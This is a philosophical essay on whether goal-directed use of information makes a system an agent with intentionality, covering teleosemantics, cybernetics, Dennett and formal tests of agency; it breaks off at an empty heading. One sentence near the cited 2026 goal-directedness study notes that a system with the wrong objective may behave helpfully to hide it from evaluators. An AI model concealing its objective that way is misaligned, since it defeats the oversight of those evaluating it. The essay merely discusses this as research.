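# Using information to pursue goals: does it make a system an agent with intentionality?

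## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

A thought about Saturn is about a planet, and a wish for rain concerns the weather. Philosophers call this property of being about or directed at something *intentionality*, and they disagree over which things have it and why. They disagree as well over what makes something an *agent*, a system that acts and does not merely have things happen in it. One answer explains aboutness and agency together, by what a system does with the information it has stored. In its strongest form it runs:

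> A system is an agent with intentionality if and only if it uses stored information to pursue goals.

The phrase "if and only if" joins two claims, either of which could be true without the other. *Sufficiency* is the claim that anything that uses stored information to pursue goals is an agent with intentionality. A device that did this but had no states about anything, or performed no actions, would be a counterexample. *Necessity* is the claim that nothing else is an agent with intentionality. A counterexample would be a being that acts, or at least thinks about the world, without stored information or without goals.

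Each claim divides again, because "agent with intentionality" names two properties, agency and intentionality. Someone could grant that some region of the visual brain has states about edges and surfaces and still deny that this region acts. The division matters because the most developed support for the claim comes from *teleosemantics*, the family of theories on which the content of a state depends on functions. Teleosemantics is primarily a theory of representation, and Papineau (2016) introduces it that way in *Teleosemantics*. Even if it succeeded completely, the claim about agency would still need an argument.

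Some philosophers reject the whole approach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) describes the phenomenal intentionality theory, which holds that some aboutness is grounded in conscious experience and that all other aboutness derives at least partly from that kind. If so, an unconscious system could pursue goals and have no aboutness beyond what it derived from conscious minds. Papineau replies that states with the same conscious character could have represented other things, or nothing.

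### Aboutness since Brentano

The modern discussion goes back to two paragraphs that the philosopher Franz Brentano published in 1874. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* separates three theses in them. The first is that mental states such as loving, judging and hoping are directed at things other than themselves. The second is that those things have what Brentano called "intentional inexistence", which scholars take to mean that they exist inside the mind, that they need not exist, or both. The third is that all mental states, and only mental states, are directed at things in this way.

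The inexistence is puzzling because people can think about things that do not exist. Cleopatra cannot kiss Caesar unless he exists, but a reader can admire Sherlock Holmes. Brentano returned to the point in 1911, writing that a cause and its effect must both exist, whereas for someone to think of something, only the thinker has to exist. He even wondered whether aboutness was a relation. Anyone who hopes to account for aboutness in terms of causes and correlations must therefore explain how a state can be about something that does not exist.

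The claim contradicts Brentano's last thesis, that no physical phenomenon shows anything like intentionality. If an animal or a machine can have intentionality because of how it uses information, and that use is an entirely physical process, then Brentano was wrong. Physicalists who believe that thoughts exist must also reject his thesis.

"Intentionality," from the Latin *tendere*, means that a mental state is directed at something. It does not mean doing things intentionally. An intention to buy bread has intentionality, but so does the belief that the bakery is shut, and believing that does not involve intending anything. Showing that a system has states about the world therefore does not show that it acts on purpose.

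### Content, information and error

The *content* of a state is what it represents, either as being so or as something to be brought about. The belief that today is sunny and the belief that today is hot concern the same day but differ in content, so on a bright, cold January morning the first is true and the second is false. Desires also have content, but their role is to change the world to match that content rather than to describe the world as it is. Elizabeth Anscombe's example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a shopping list. A shopper uses the list as instructions, while a detective following the shopper writes an identical list as a record. If the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the shopper has bought the wrong thing, whereas the detective has written the wrong thing. States that work like the shopper's list are *directive representations*, whose function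 is to bring about what they represent.

The "information" in the claim is *natural information*, a dependable correlation between a state and a condition in the world. This is a weaker notion than content. Smoke means fire, spots on a face mean measles, and the height of a mercury column means a certain temperature. Paul Grice called this natural meaning, and Fred Dretske turned it into a theory of information, on which a device carries information about a property if, by some law, it would not be in the state it is in unless something had that property. Natural information is common, and it is never false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that, on Dretske's definition, if a state indicates that something is so, then it is so. A fuel gauge stuck at half when the tank is empty therefore carries no information about the fuel,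 rather than false information.

A *representation*, by contrast, can be wrong or go unfulfilled. Many philosophers therefore treat the possibility of error as the test of whether something represents. A state is a belief that today is sunny only if it is true on sunny days and false on others. If it could not be false whatever the weather, it would rule nothing out, and there would be no reason to say it was about sunshine rather than rain. An observer can learn a great deal from a correlation, but nothing in the correlation makes any one occurrence of the state a mistake.

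The test for representation is whether the system that forms a state can get things wrong, even if that particular state can't be false. The belief that five is prime is always true, but it is surely a representation, and a person who holds it could also have mistakenly come to believe that nine is prime.

### Functions and goals

Functions seem promising as an explanation of aboutness because things with functions, like representations, can go wrong. A damaged heart still has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to do so. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, neither a heart nor a stomach is about anything. Ruth Millikan, a founder of teleosemantics along with Papineau, claims only that a function is necessary for aboutness. She argues that anything that represents must be able to misrepresent, that to misrepresent is to malfunction, and that only things with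 functions can malfunction. Tyler Burge disputes the second step, arguing that malfunction is a practical failure and falsehood is a different kind of failure.

A *goal* is an outcome that the activity of a whole system is for, so that the system can succeed or fail at it. A thirsty monkey that finds the stream dry may go on to a pool, but its goal throughout is water. A heart also contributes to something and can fail, yet it does not pursue a goal. The difference is supposed to be that the monkey is a whole system and the heart is only part of one.

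It can be unclear which system a goal belongs to. Papineau stresses that bodies consist of nested components, each with its own function: the heart is part of the cardiovascular system, which is part of the animal. The temperature-regulating system keeps the body near a fixed temperature, but that temperature could be a goal of the regulating system, of the animal, or of neither. Functions can't settle the matter, because every level has them. A defender of the claim needs some further reason to treat the animal as the thing that succeeds or fails, and that reason must not also imply that its kidneys have goals. A separate difficulty is that a system's *external purpose*, the end it serves for its maker or user, need not be a goal of the system at all.

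### Original, derived and intrinsic intentionality

A road sign with a leaping deer on it is about deer because road authorities gave it that meaning and drivers read it accordingly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* groups signposts with pictures and words, because their aboutness seems to come from the minds that produce them. This is *derived* intentionality. *Original* intentionality does not come from any other intentionality, and Papineau argues that some of it must exist if anything is to have meaning. A sentence means what it does because speakers connect it with a certain thought. If that thought got its meaning from a further thought that interpreted it, the further thought would need another to interpret it, and so on without end.

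Intentionality is *intrinsic* if it does not depend on anyone's interpretation, whatever its origin. The deer sign lacks intrinsic intentionality because it would represent nothing if no one were left to read it. A thought that the bridge is closed seems to have it, since the thinker can act on the thought without anyone interpreting it first.

A map is harder to classify. Its intentionality is derived, because its conventions come from people. But given those conventions, the map may show that two villages are closer to each other than either is to the river, even if neither the cartographer nor any reader ever noticed. What the map represents therefore depends partly on people's interpretation and partly on the marks themselves. Van Moer (2006), in *The intentionality of formal systems*, argues that intentionality can be partly intrinsic and partly relative to an observer. He also complains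 that many philosophers confuse "original" with "intrinsic", and that the literature has no strict definition of "intrinsic".

Original and intrinsic intentionality are easy to confuse because the usual examples don't separate them. Road signs have neither, and human thoughts are supposed to have both. Suppose, though, that a laboratory assembles a working frog cell by cell, and its engineers intend a certain nerve signal to stand for prey. The signal's aboutness comes from their plans, so it is not original. Suppose the engineers then die and their notes are destroyed, but the frog still catches insects and the signal still guides its tongue. If a state's content depends on what the state does in the animal, the signal is still about prey with no one left to interpret it, so its aboutness is intrinsic but not original. One may reject that theory of content, but the description is coherent,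 which is enough to show that the two words differ in meaning. Horst's *Symbols, Computation* (2012) draws a similar distinction within derived intentionality, between intentionality that is caused by other intentionality and intentionality that depends on it conceptually.

The distinction matters for a well-known argument that computers cannot think. *The Biological plausibility of Dennett's Account* summarises the argument as saying that human intentionality is intrinsic, while a computer's is parasitic on its programmer's, and therefore computers cannot think. But even if programmers gave a computer's states their meaning, it takes a further premise to show that those states have no meaning apart from interpreters.

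Daniel Dennett answers the argument by holding that human intentionality is derived too, since natural selection designed us. In *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006), Adams and Aizawa write that he appears to argue for four claims: that humans lack original intentionality, that they have only the derived kind, that there is no distinction between the kinds, and that original intentionality does not exist. They contend that he establishes none of these for the contents of thoughts. The second and third claims also conflict, because saying that humans have *only* derived intentionality assumes a distinction between the kinds.

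A simpler difficulty is that derived intentionality has to come from other intentionality, and natural selection has no thoughts. So human minds may be entirely the product of selection and still have original intentionality in the sense defined above, unless selection "designed" us in more than a figurative sense.

Dennett has a better point about intrinsic intentionality, which Millikan sets out in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (2021). Taking what Dennett calls the intentional stance means treating a thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For him, she reports, people use this stance to work out the purposes of both engineers and nature, so there is always some freedom in how to interpret those purposes. If that is right, an evolved state could have an entirely mindless origin and still have no content apart from interpretation. Millikan agrees with Dennett about the importance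 of natural selection but disagrees with him about meaning. A teleosemanticist who wants intentionality to be intrinsic has to side with her on meaning.

### The threat of circularity

A hiker uses a map by reading it, believing what it shows and choosing a path. Goals, in everyday speech, are things that somebody wants. With these senses of "use" and "goal", the claim becomes that a system has states about the world if and only if it has beliefs and wants. That is presumably true, but the claim was supposed to explain how states such as beliefs and wants can be about the world.

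The term "information" can also presuppose the intentionality it is meant to explain. Dretske's first definition of carrying information, in 1981, referred to background knowledge. Knowledge is itself about things, so he had to replace it with fixed background conditions before the definition could support a theory of content.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories, functions that ground original intentionality cannot themselves depend on other intentional phenomena. A computer's trackpad is for moving the cursor because designers or users intend it to be, so this kind of *design function* presupposes minds. Most teleosemanticists therefore turn to *selected-effect functions*, which depend on the past effects for which selection kept items of a given type. The rule applies only to original intentionality, where the explanation starts. If someone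 could first explain the engineers' minds without circularity, they could then explain the laboratory frog by way of the engineers without circularity.

"Use" is the easier term to define without circularity. Papineau keeps the idea that a representation means what its interpreter takes it to mean, but he counts acting as interpreting. A system interprets a state as signifying some condition when the state leads it to act in a way appropriate to that condition. No further thought is needed, so the regress stops. But the account now depends on ends, because an action is appropriate only relative to some end. Running up a tree is appropriate when a leopard is present if the end is to stay alive. Papineau takes the ends from biology. If they depended on minds, defining "goal" would bring back the circularity he removed from "use".

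Teleosemanticists insist that their norms are descriptive and carry no value judgments. To say that a heart is supposed to pump is to say what counts as its working properly, which implies nothing about what anyone ought to do. If their norms were prescriptive, teleosemanticists would be deriving an "ought" from an "is", which David Hume warned against.

### What a non-circular account must deliver

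Such an account has to say which states represent and what each of them represents. A theory might show that a signal in an animal's brain has some content but leave open whether the content is food, movement or a pattern of light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these the representational status question and the content-determination question, and notes that the debate has tended to concentrate on content. Neglecting status is risky for anyone who wants to defend sufficiency, because a theory can neatly assign contents to things that represent nothing.

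The requirements for content are fairly strict. Van Hateren, who offers his own naturalistic theory, expects intentionality to be directed and determinate, and to allow for error and for objects that are abstract or do not exist.

A theory of representation could meet all these requirements and still leave open whose goals are being pursued. When a bee dances and others fly to the flowers, the goal might belong to the dancer, the bees that follow or the colony. The claim is about a system that uses information to pursue goals, so the information, its use and the goals must all belong to that same system.

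Simple devices, animals and AI systems raise different problems for such an account. A thermostat registers a room's temperature and switches the heating on and off to match a setting, so on a generous reading it already meets the condition. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, mostly insects but sometimes pellets, and no designer decided what its visual signals should mean. A language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, stores much that correlates with the world, but people built it for their own purposes, and its readers may be supplying the meaning of what it writes.

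## Does goal-seeking behaviour suffice?

A thermostat and a thirsty monkey both keep working towards an outcome when something gets in the way. If that were enough for having a goal, a great many machines would have goals. The threat of circularity would also disappear, because an observer can describe the pattern without mentioning wants, beliefs or designers.

### Control by feedback

The idea took its modern form in wartime engineering. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces it to Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow's attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which would use tracking data to forecast where an enemy plane would be when a shell arrived. They later wrote a general account of purpose with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. Their paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), considers only an object's inputs and outputs, not its internal structure. It defines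 behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where a goal is a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to some other object or event.

Rosenblueth and colleagues did not think that every machine behaves purposefully. People design clocks for a purpose, but a clock's movement does not tend towards any particular final condition. Someone can fire a gun at a target or at random, so aiming at a target is not part of how the gun itself works. A target-seeking torpedo is different, because signals from the target steer it through *negative feedback*: the gap between where the torpedo is and where it needs to be controls its movement, and the correction shrinks the gap. They reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by negative feedback.

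A household thermostat works on the same principle. Suppose the owner sets it to 20°C, and it turns the heater on when its sensor reads 19.5 and off at 20.5. For simplicity, assume the room loses 1 degree an hour and the heater adds 3, for a net gain of 2 while the heater is on. On a cold morning the sensor reads 17, so the heater runs for an hour and three quarters, until the room reaches 20.5. The room then cools for an hour, the heater runs for half an hour, and the cycle repeats. If someone opens a window and the room starts losing 2 degrees an hour, the heater takes an hour to warm it from 19.5 to 20.5, and the room cools again in half an hour. The heater is now on two thirds of the time instead of one third, but the room stays within half a degree of the setting. The thermostat responds only to the difference between the reading and the setting, and has no information about the window.

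The heater comes on because of the current reading, and the warm room comes later, so nothing here requires the future to cause the present. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought teleology had fallen into disrepute mainly because people took it to involve causes that come after their effects.

The paper also uses feedback to explain one way that goal-seeking fails. A machine that follows a moving light may overshoot, correct too strongly, overshoot further the other way, and finally miss. Similarly, when patients with damage to the cerebellum lift a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth. The paper suggests that the cerebellum's main job is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

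### Persistence, plasticity and a marble in a bowl

Later philosophers, especially Ernest Nagel, tried to say more exactly what such systems have in common. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, summarises their answer with two terms. A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is *persistent* if, within limits, it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome. The thermostat is both plastic and persistent, as is a falcon that heads for its prey from any corner of a field and changes course when the prey runs.

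On this view, a system's history is irrelevant to what goals it has. A device that came together by accident could have a goal, and a weapon could have a goal its designer never intended. The view also reverses the order of explanation in teleosemantics. Teleosemanticists hope to explain goals in terms of functions, but Nagel held that an item has a function because it contributes to a goal, as shivering contributes to keeping the body at 37°C. If Nagel were right about goals, we could explain them without appealing to natural selection or design.

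A marble in a bowl is also plastic and persistent, since it rolls to the bottom from any point on the side and rolls back if nudged. Yet nobody thinks the marble is trying to get there. Nagel replied that the governing variables in a goal-directed system must be independent of one another. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* tests several readings of this condition against increasingly elaborate pendulums.

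If Nagel's condition requires only that two independent variables affect the system, a pendulum on a rubber band meets it, since temperature changes the band's length and gravity pulls on the bob. If it requires two independent *restoring* forces, a steel bob hanging above a magnet meets it. Nagel could instead require the disturbing forces to be independent of the restoring ones, but that would exclude real goal-directed systems, which work by matching the restoring forces to the disturbing ones. His last version makes an exception for any match that the system's own construction brings about. In a steam engine, for example, the spread of the speed governor's arms depends on the engine's speed only while the governor is connected. But Bedau points out that a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl only while the bowl is intact, so the bowl's construction brings about the match there too.

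Bedau objects to the view that goals depend partly on the observer, and that the marble lacks one because nobody cares where it ends up. He argues that there are surely undiscovered organisms whose goals interest nobody, and that taking an interest in a marble does not give it a goal. These objections seem to me decisive for anyone who thinks animals had goals before there were people. Nagel was less sure that the line between goal-directed and other systems is objective. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* describes him recalling that physicists before Newton regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, and leaving open whether the modern distinction always has a basis in how the systems are organised.

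### A cat at an empty mousehole

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the 1943 paper, and Rosenblueth and Wiener complained in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that there was "little, if anything" in it to which he did not object. Among other things, he objected to the word "correlation" and to the statement that a system may reach a final condition. Both ideas run into difficulty when the thing sought does not exist. In Israel Scheffler's example, a cat crouches in front of an empty mousehole. No mouse is sending signals to the cat, and the cat cannot come to stand in any relation to a mouse that isn't there, yet it is surely waiting for one. Brentano's puzzle about thoughts of things that don't exist thus arises for goals too.

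The fact that a cat would chase a mouse if one appeared does not show that the cat is after a mouse. As Scheffler noted, the cat would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, and it is not crouching there to get cream. The conditional can also be false of a cat that is after a mouse. In Tugby's example, the owner would produce some salmon just as the mouse came out, and the cat would lose interest in the mouse. Adding "provided nothing interferes" does not help, because we could not list every possible interference, and defining interference as whatever stops the cat from catching the mouse makes the conditional trivial.

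Tugby takes these failures as a reason to consider goal-directedness a real property that explains the conditionals and does not reduce to them. Alternatively, the cat's goal could be whatever some state inside it represents as the thing to be brought about. That would distinguish a cat seeking mice from one seeking cream even when neither is present. Tugby doubts that simple goal-directed systems have such states. The proposal also creates a problem for anyone defending the claim about agency and intentionality, because it uses representation to explain goals, which were supposed to help explain representation.

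### The intentional stance

Someone who takes the intentional stance towards the cat works out what it ought to believe given its senses and its past, and what it ought to want given its needs, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, having beliefs and desires consists in being reliably predictable in this way, so no one has to find a representation of a mouse in the cat's brain. Even if the mouse has left the hole by another exit, one can predict that the cat will wait, because it has just seen the mouse run in and ought to believe that the mouse is still there.

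We can also predict a system's behaviour from the physical stance, using the laws of physics, or from the design stance, assuming that it will work as designed. The design stance is enough to predict that a thermostat will switch on at 19.5 degrees, and adding that it believes the room is cold lets us predict nothing more. Dennett nevertheless regards the difference between thermostats and people as one of degree. In his essay "True Believers", he says that the same control device, with a different sensor and switch, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Because so little connects the device's states to temperature in particular, they have hardly any content.

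A common objection to Dennett is that he makes agency depend on an observer. A being that could predict every movement of the cat's muscles from physics alone would have no use for the intentional stance, but the cat would presumably still want the mouse. Dennett answered in "Real Patterns" (1991) that data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than a list of every element, whether or not anyone has found that description. The being would therefore be missing a real pattern in the cat's behaviour.

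This answers the charge for actual observers. But Dennett also accepts that two interpreters might find different patterns in the same behaviour, attribute different beliefs, and predict about equally well, with no deeper fact to settle which of them is right. A theory of content that allows this will often leave open what a state represents. Ned Block raised a different problem by imagining a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks the replies up. One could predict its conversation by treating it as intelligent, although nothing in it seems to think. If Block is right, the machine lacks intelligence because of how it produces its behaviour, and the behaviour alone would not reveal this.

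### Would the system adapt?

Laurent Orseau and colleagues (2018) also use compression in their formal definition of agents, which counts a system as an agent if its behaviour can be described more briefly by citing an objective. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that a rock of just the right size to block a pipe might then qualify, because it happens to be optimal for reducing the flow. They instead define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, if its actions affected the world differently. The rock doesn't meet this definition, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

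In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, 0.3. If the ice is changed so that the mouse slides the wrong way with probability 0.75, these two chances swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn about the ice will choose left in order to end up on the right. This switch is the evidence of agency, because it shows that the mouse's rule for choosing actions changes when the experimenter alters how actions lead to outcomes.

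The thermostat fails this test. Suppose an electrician rewires the heater so that it cools the room. At 17 degrees the thermostat switches it on, the room gets colder, and the thermostat leaves it on. Opening a window changed how long the heater ran, but neither the window nor the rewiring changes the rule "on below 19.5, off above 20.5". Kenton and colleagues add that the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewired heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its policy to get more reward. Training in a different environment would produce a different policy, but the policy generally stays fixed once training ends, so the policy alone is not an agent.

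This is a stricter test than feedback, but a simple device could still pass it. A thermostat could try its switch both ways for ten minutes each morning and keep whichever setting moves the temperature towards 20 degrees. After the rewiring, it would reverse its rule. It would then be an agent under this definition, but hardly anyone would conclude that it had thoughts about the room. Adaptation may be good evidence of goal-directed influence, which Kenton and colleagues want to detect, without being evidence of intentionality.

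### Testing for intentions

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use a similar method to identify which outcomes an agent intends. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some alternative action would have been just as good for it, had that alternative been guaranteed to produce the outcome too. Let π be the policy the agent follows, π′ an alternative, U the agent's utility and Y a set of outcomes. The agent intends the outcomes in Y if, for some π′,

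E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π],

and no smaller set would do. (The full definition also specifies the circumstances in which the agent intends each outcome.) Their example is Alice, who waters her plants to make them grow. Suppose growth is worth 10 to her and watering costs her 1. Watering yields 9 and doing nothing yields 0, but doing nothing would yield 10 if the plants were certain to grow anyway. So she intends the growth. She also wets the path, but a guarantee that the path will get wet leaves doing nothing at 0, so she does not intend that.

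Applying the inequality requires knowing what the agent values and how it thinks the world works. Since these are hard to determine for an AI system, Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version, in which one fixes the outcome and sees whether the agent changes its policy. Suppose that when a room is at 17 degrees, someone lights a stove that is certain to bring it to 20 within the hour. A person who wanted only a warm room would leave the heater off. The thermostat still reads 17 and switches the heater on, so on this test it does not intend the later warmth. Its policy stays the same, although the heater will run for less time that evening because the stove raises the reading sooner.

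Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural test to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, and some of the results were plausible. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 urged them to call an ambulance. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. According to the test, GPT-4 had intended to get an ambulance called. In another case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive. Applied naively, the test absurdly implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence made the request look dangerous. A change in behaviour shows that the added information made a difference, but it can do so for many reasons.

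Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition may ascribe intentions to "a very broad range of systems". They prove that it agrees with the definition based on the agent's own beliefs if the agent is *robustly optimal*, meaning that it does the best thing under every intervention, and changes policy only when the change makes it strictly better off. That is a severe restriction here, because such an agent acts as though it had an accurate picture of the world. One of their examples shows why beliefs matter. A man sets out to kill his uncle, loses control of his car on the way and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He did not intend to kill the pedestrian, because he didn't know who it was. The proof is therefore least useful for mistaken agents, and the possibility of being mistaken is what distinguished representation from natural information.

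More recent work mostly measures goal-directedness by degrees. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists Maximum Entropy Goal-Directedness as a formal measure of how consistently a system pursues an objective. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose a Functional Intentionality Test that scores AI systems on purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. They draw these dimensions from American case law and philosophical accounts of intent, and leave further validation to future work. By "intentionality" they mean something close to acting with intent, not aboutness. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a system gets the lowest score for purpose if it has "no goal representation" and its behaviour is purely reactive. But behaviour that looks purposeful does not show that a goal representation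 produced it, as Block's machine illustrates.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines internal representations as well as behaviour, partly for safety reasons. A system with the wrong objective may still behave helpfully because doing so serves that objective. An evaluator who sees only its helpful behaviour cannot distinguish it from a system with the right objective.

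### Error and ownership

Behaviour can show that a system reliably reaches an outcome, and experiments can show that it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Neither is enough to determine when the system has made a mistake. Suppose someone puts a lamp next to the thermostat, so that the sensor reads 20 while the rest of the room is at 16, and the heater stays off. We could say that the thermostat is failing to keep the room at 20 because it has misrepresented the temperature, or that it is succeeding at keeping the air around its sensor at 20 and has misrepresented nothing. Its behaviour fits both descriptions. Bedau makes the general point that if persistence and plasticity determined a system's goal, a malfunctioning system would just have a different goal, the one it now persistently reaches. To say that the thermostat has made a mistake, we need a standard that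 its current behaviour doesn't provide. The owner's intentions provide one, but that standard comes from the owner rather than the thermostat.

Goal-seeking behaviour doesn't settle whose goal is being pursued. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes Rosenblueth and Wiener, who asked in 1950 what difference it makes to the analysis whether a human or a mechanism is steering a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. It may make no difference to predicting the car's path. But if a human is steering, the aim is the driver's and the car is only a means to it. If a mechanism is steering, the aim might belong to the car, to the engineer who built it, or to both. Hans Jonas would object that the car serves a purpose without having one. The path is the same in every case, so it can't show whose aim it is. Kenton and colleagues face the same difficulty when they count the thermostat and its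 creation process as one agent, since that process includes designers who already have goals.

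## How can information come to be about something?

If a system's behaviour can't show when it has made a mistake, perhaps the causes of its inner states can. A thermometer normally reads 20 because it is 20 degrees, and people normally come to believe there is a cat in the garden because there is one. On the simplest such theory, the *crude causal theory*, a state R represents that an F is present if and only if the presence of an F causes every R. The theory isn't circular, since it mentions only causes. But as the philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out in 1987, it makes mistakes impossible.

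### The disjunction problem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the point with a woman called Joan, who mistakes a small fox for a cat. Suppose that until now only cats have caused a certain state in Joan, K, which we would ordinarily call her belief that a cat is present. Then a small fox runs past and causes K. According to the theory, K represents cats only if a cat causes every instance of K. Since a fox caused this one, K must instead represent that a cat *or a small fox* is present, which is the condition that covers all of K's causes. A small fox is present, so Joan's belief is true. If a rolled-up jumper also causes K next week, K will turn out to mean "cat, small fox or rolled-up jumper", and her belief will again be true.

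Fodor called this the *disjunction problem* because the theory puts an "or" into contents that shouldn't have one. Explaining how Joan can be wrong is the same task as explaining why K means *cat*, since she is wrong only if K doesn't apply to foxes.

Saying instead that K represents whatever causes it most often seems to give the wrong answer in some cases. A rabbit that bolts at every rustle may be fleeing the wind nine times out of ten, but its alarm is still presumably about predators. Saying that K represents whatever would cause it in ideal conditions, such as good light and a short distance, requires a way to identify those conditions. If they are simply the ones in which only cats cause K, we have used K's content to choose the conditions that were supposed to determine that content.

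### Functions from selection

Functions offer a standard that doesn't mention content. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise that doctors find useful, but their function is to pump. In the 1970s Larry Wright proposed, roughly, that an item's function is the effect that explains why the item is there. Millikan and Karen Neander tied this idea to selection. On Neander's 1991 definition, an item in an organism's body has the function of doing what earlier items of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and so caused natural selection to favour the genotype behind the item. Inclusive fitness is, roughly, an organism's success in passing on its genes, including through relatives.

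A damaged heart keeps its function on this definition, because the function depends on the history of hearts as a type, not on what a particular heart can do. If a heart's function were just something it is disposed to do, a heart that lost the ability to do it would also lose the function, and so would not count as malfunctioning. Philosophers who define functions without appealing to history need another standard for what counts as malfunctioning.

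The definition must be adjusted for traits whose use has changed. Selection once favoured the forelimbs of penguins' ancestors for flight, but a penguin's flippers are not for flying. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore count only recent selection. A trait that every member of a species already has can still meet this condition, as long as selection keeps removing harmful new mutations.

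A harder problem is that selection usually favours a trait for a chain of effects. In an example of Neander's, a change in the shape of antelopes' haemoglobin increases their uptake of oxygen, which lets them climb higher and reach richer summer pasture. The better food improves their health and their chances of reproducing. Each of these effects helps the new haemoglobin to spread. A theory that derives content from functions therefore needs a way to pick out which effect in such a chain determines the content.

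Processes other than natural selection might also confer functions. Papineau and Dretske both appeal to learning. If a dog runs to the kitchen when it hears a tin rattle, and the food it finds there strengthens the habit, then the brain state behind the habit has a function, even if no ancestor had a brain state with that function. Millikan adds the selection of cultural items. She also argues that something new, perhaps a thought no one has had before, can derive a function from the mechanism that produced it. Justin Garson also counts differential retention, in which some items last while others disappear, even if none of them copies itself. Connections in the brain could then acquire functions because the brain kept them and lost others. But retention alone can't be sufficient, since hard pebbles outlast soft ones on a beach without hardness having a function.

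### Having the function of indicating

Dretske combined functions with natural information, which he called *indication*. In his revised definition, a particular state of type R indicates that a condition C obtains if and only if C does obtain and

P(C | R) = 1,

given certain fixed background conditions, or "channel conditions". Indication is never false, but an item can have the function of indicating something and fail to perform it, so Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. The stuck fuel gauge still has the function of indicating the level, so it misrepresents the empty tank as half full. The gauge's function comes from its designers. In animals, selection or learning would have to supply it.

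The definition of indication is strict. Suppose cats cause 98 of every 100 occurrences of Joan's K, and small foxes cause the other two. Then the probability of a cat given K is 0.98, which is less than 1, so K doesn't indicate a cat even when a cat is right in front of her. It indicates only that a cat or a small fox is present. Dretske could make the absence of foxes a channel condition, which would raise the probability to 1, but then whether K indicates cats depends on what we are allowed to count as a channel condition. If K has never indicated cats, it is hard to see how it could have acquired the function of indicating them.

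### The magnetic bacteria

Dretske saw that even where the correlation is good enough, a state's function may not single out one content. His example was a kind of ocean bacterium to which oxygen is toxic. It contains a magnetosome, a chainlike structure of magnetite (Chang and Kirschvink 1989) that works as a compass needle. In the northern hemisphere the earth's magnetic field slopes downwards towards the north, so a bacterium that follows the field swims down into sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacterium may swim up into oxygen-rich water and die.

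Dretske was looking for "nature's way of making a mistake", and this seems to be one. If the magnetosome's function is to indicate where the oxygen-free sediment is, it has misrepresented the sediment's location. But its function could equally be to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. The bar magnet changed the local field, so on this description the magnetosome represented the field correctly, and the bacterium died because magnetic north was in an unusual place. The history of selection fits both descriptions, because ancestral magnetosomes indicated the sediment *by* indicating the field.

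We could accept this about bacteria, which perhaps represent nothing at all, but the same problem arises for human vision. Someone who sees a chair across the room represents a solid object several metres away, not the light it reflects or the activity in their retinas. That is why they walk over to it before sitting down. The state that carries information about the chair also carries information about the light and the retinas, and selection for carrying information about the chair was also selection for carrying information about the other two. The *distality problem* is to explain why the state represents the distant cause rather than a nearer one.

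A second way of detecting the same thing doesn't solve the problem. If the bacteria could also find the sediment by the dimness of the light, the candidate nearby content would be another disjunction, "magnetic north or dim light". In 1986 Dretske suggested that an animal represents something distant only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect it. An animal that has learnt to recognise water by its glitter might later learn to recognise it by its sound, the smell of wet mud, and a bell that someone rings beside the trough. No fixed list of nearby signs would cover everything that could come to set off the state, but the water would stay the same as the signs changed.

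It is controversial whether this works. At any moment the animal has learnt only finitely many signs, so a critic can say that the content at that moment is the disjunction of those signs. Dretske would have to explain why the possibility of learning more signs later rules this out. His requirement also seems to rule out misrepresentation in innate perceptual systems. By 1988 he appears to have dropped it as a general condition on determinate content, but he still required learning for the kind of content that explains behaviour, which is central to his theory of agency. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argued that this later attempt to "marry correlation and function" also fails to produce representation, though its failure points towards a better theory.

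### Neander's theory

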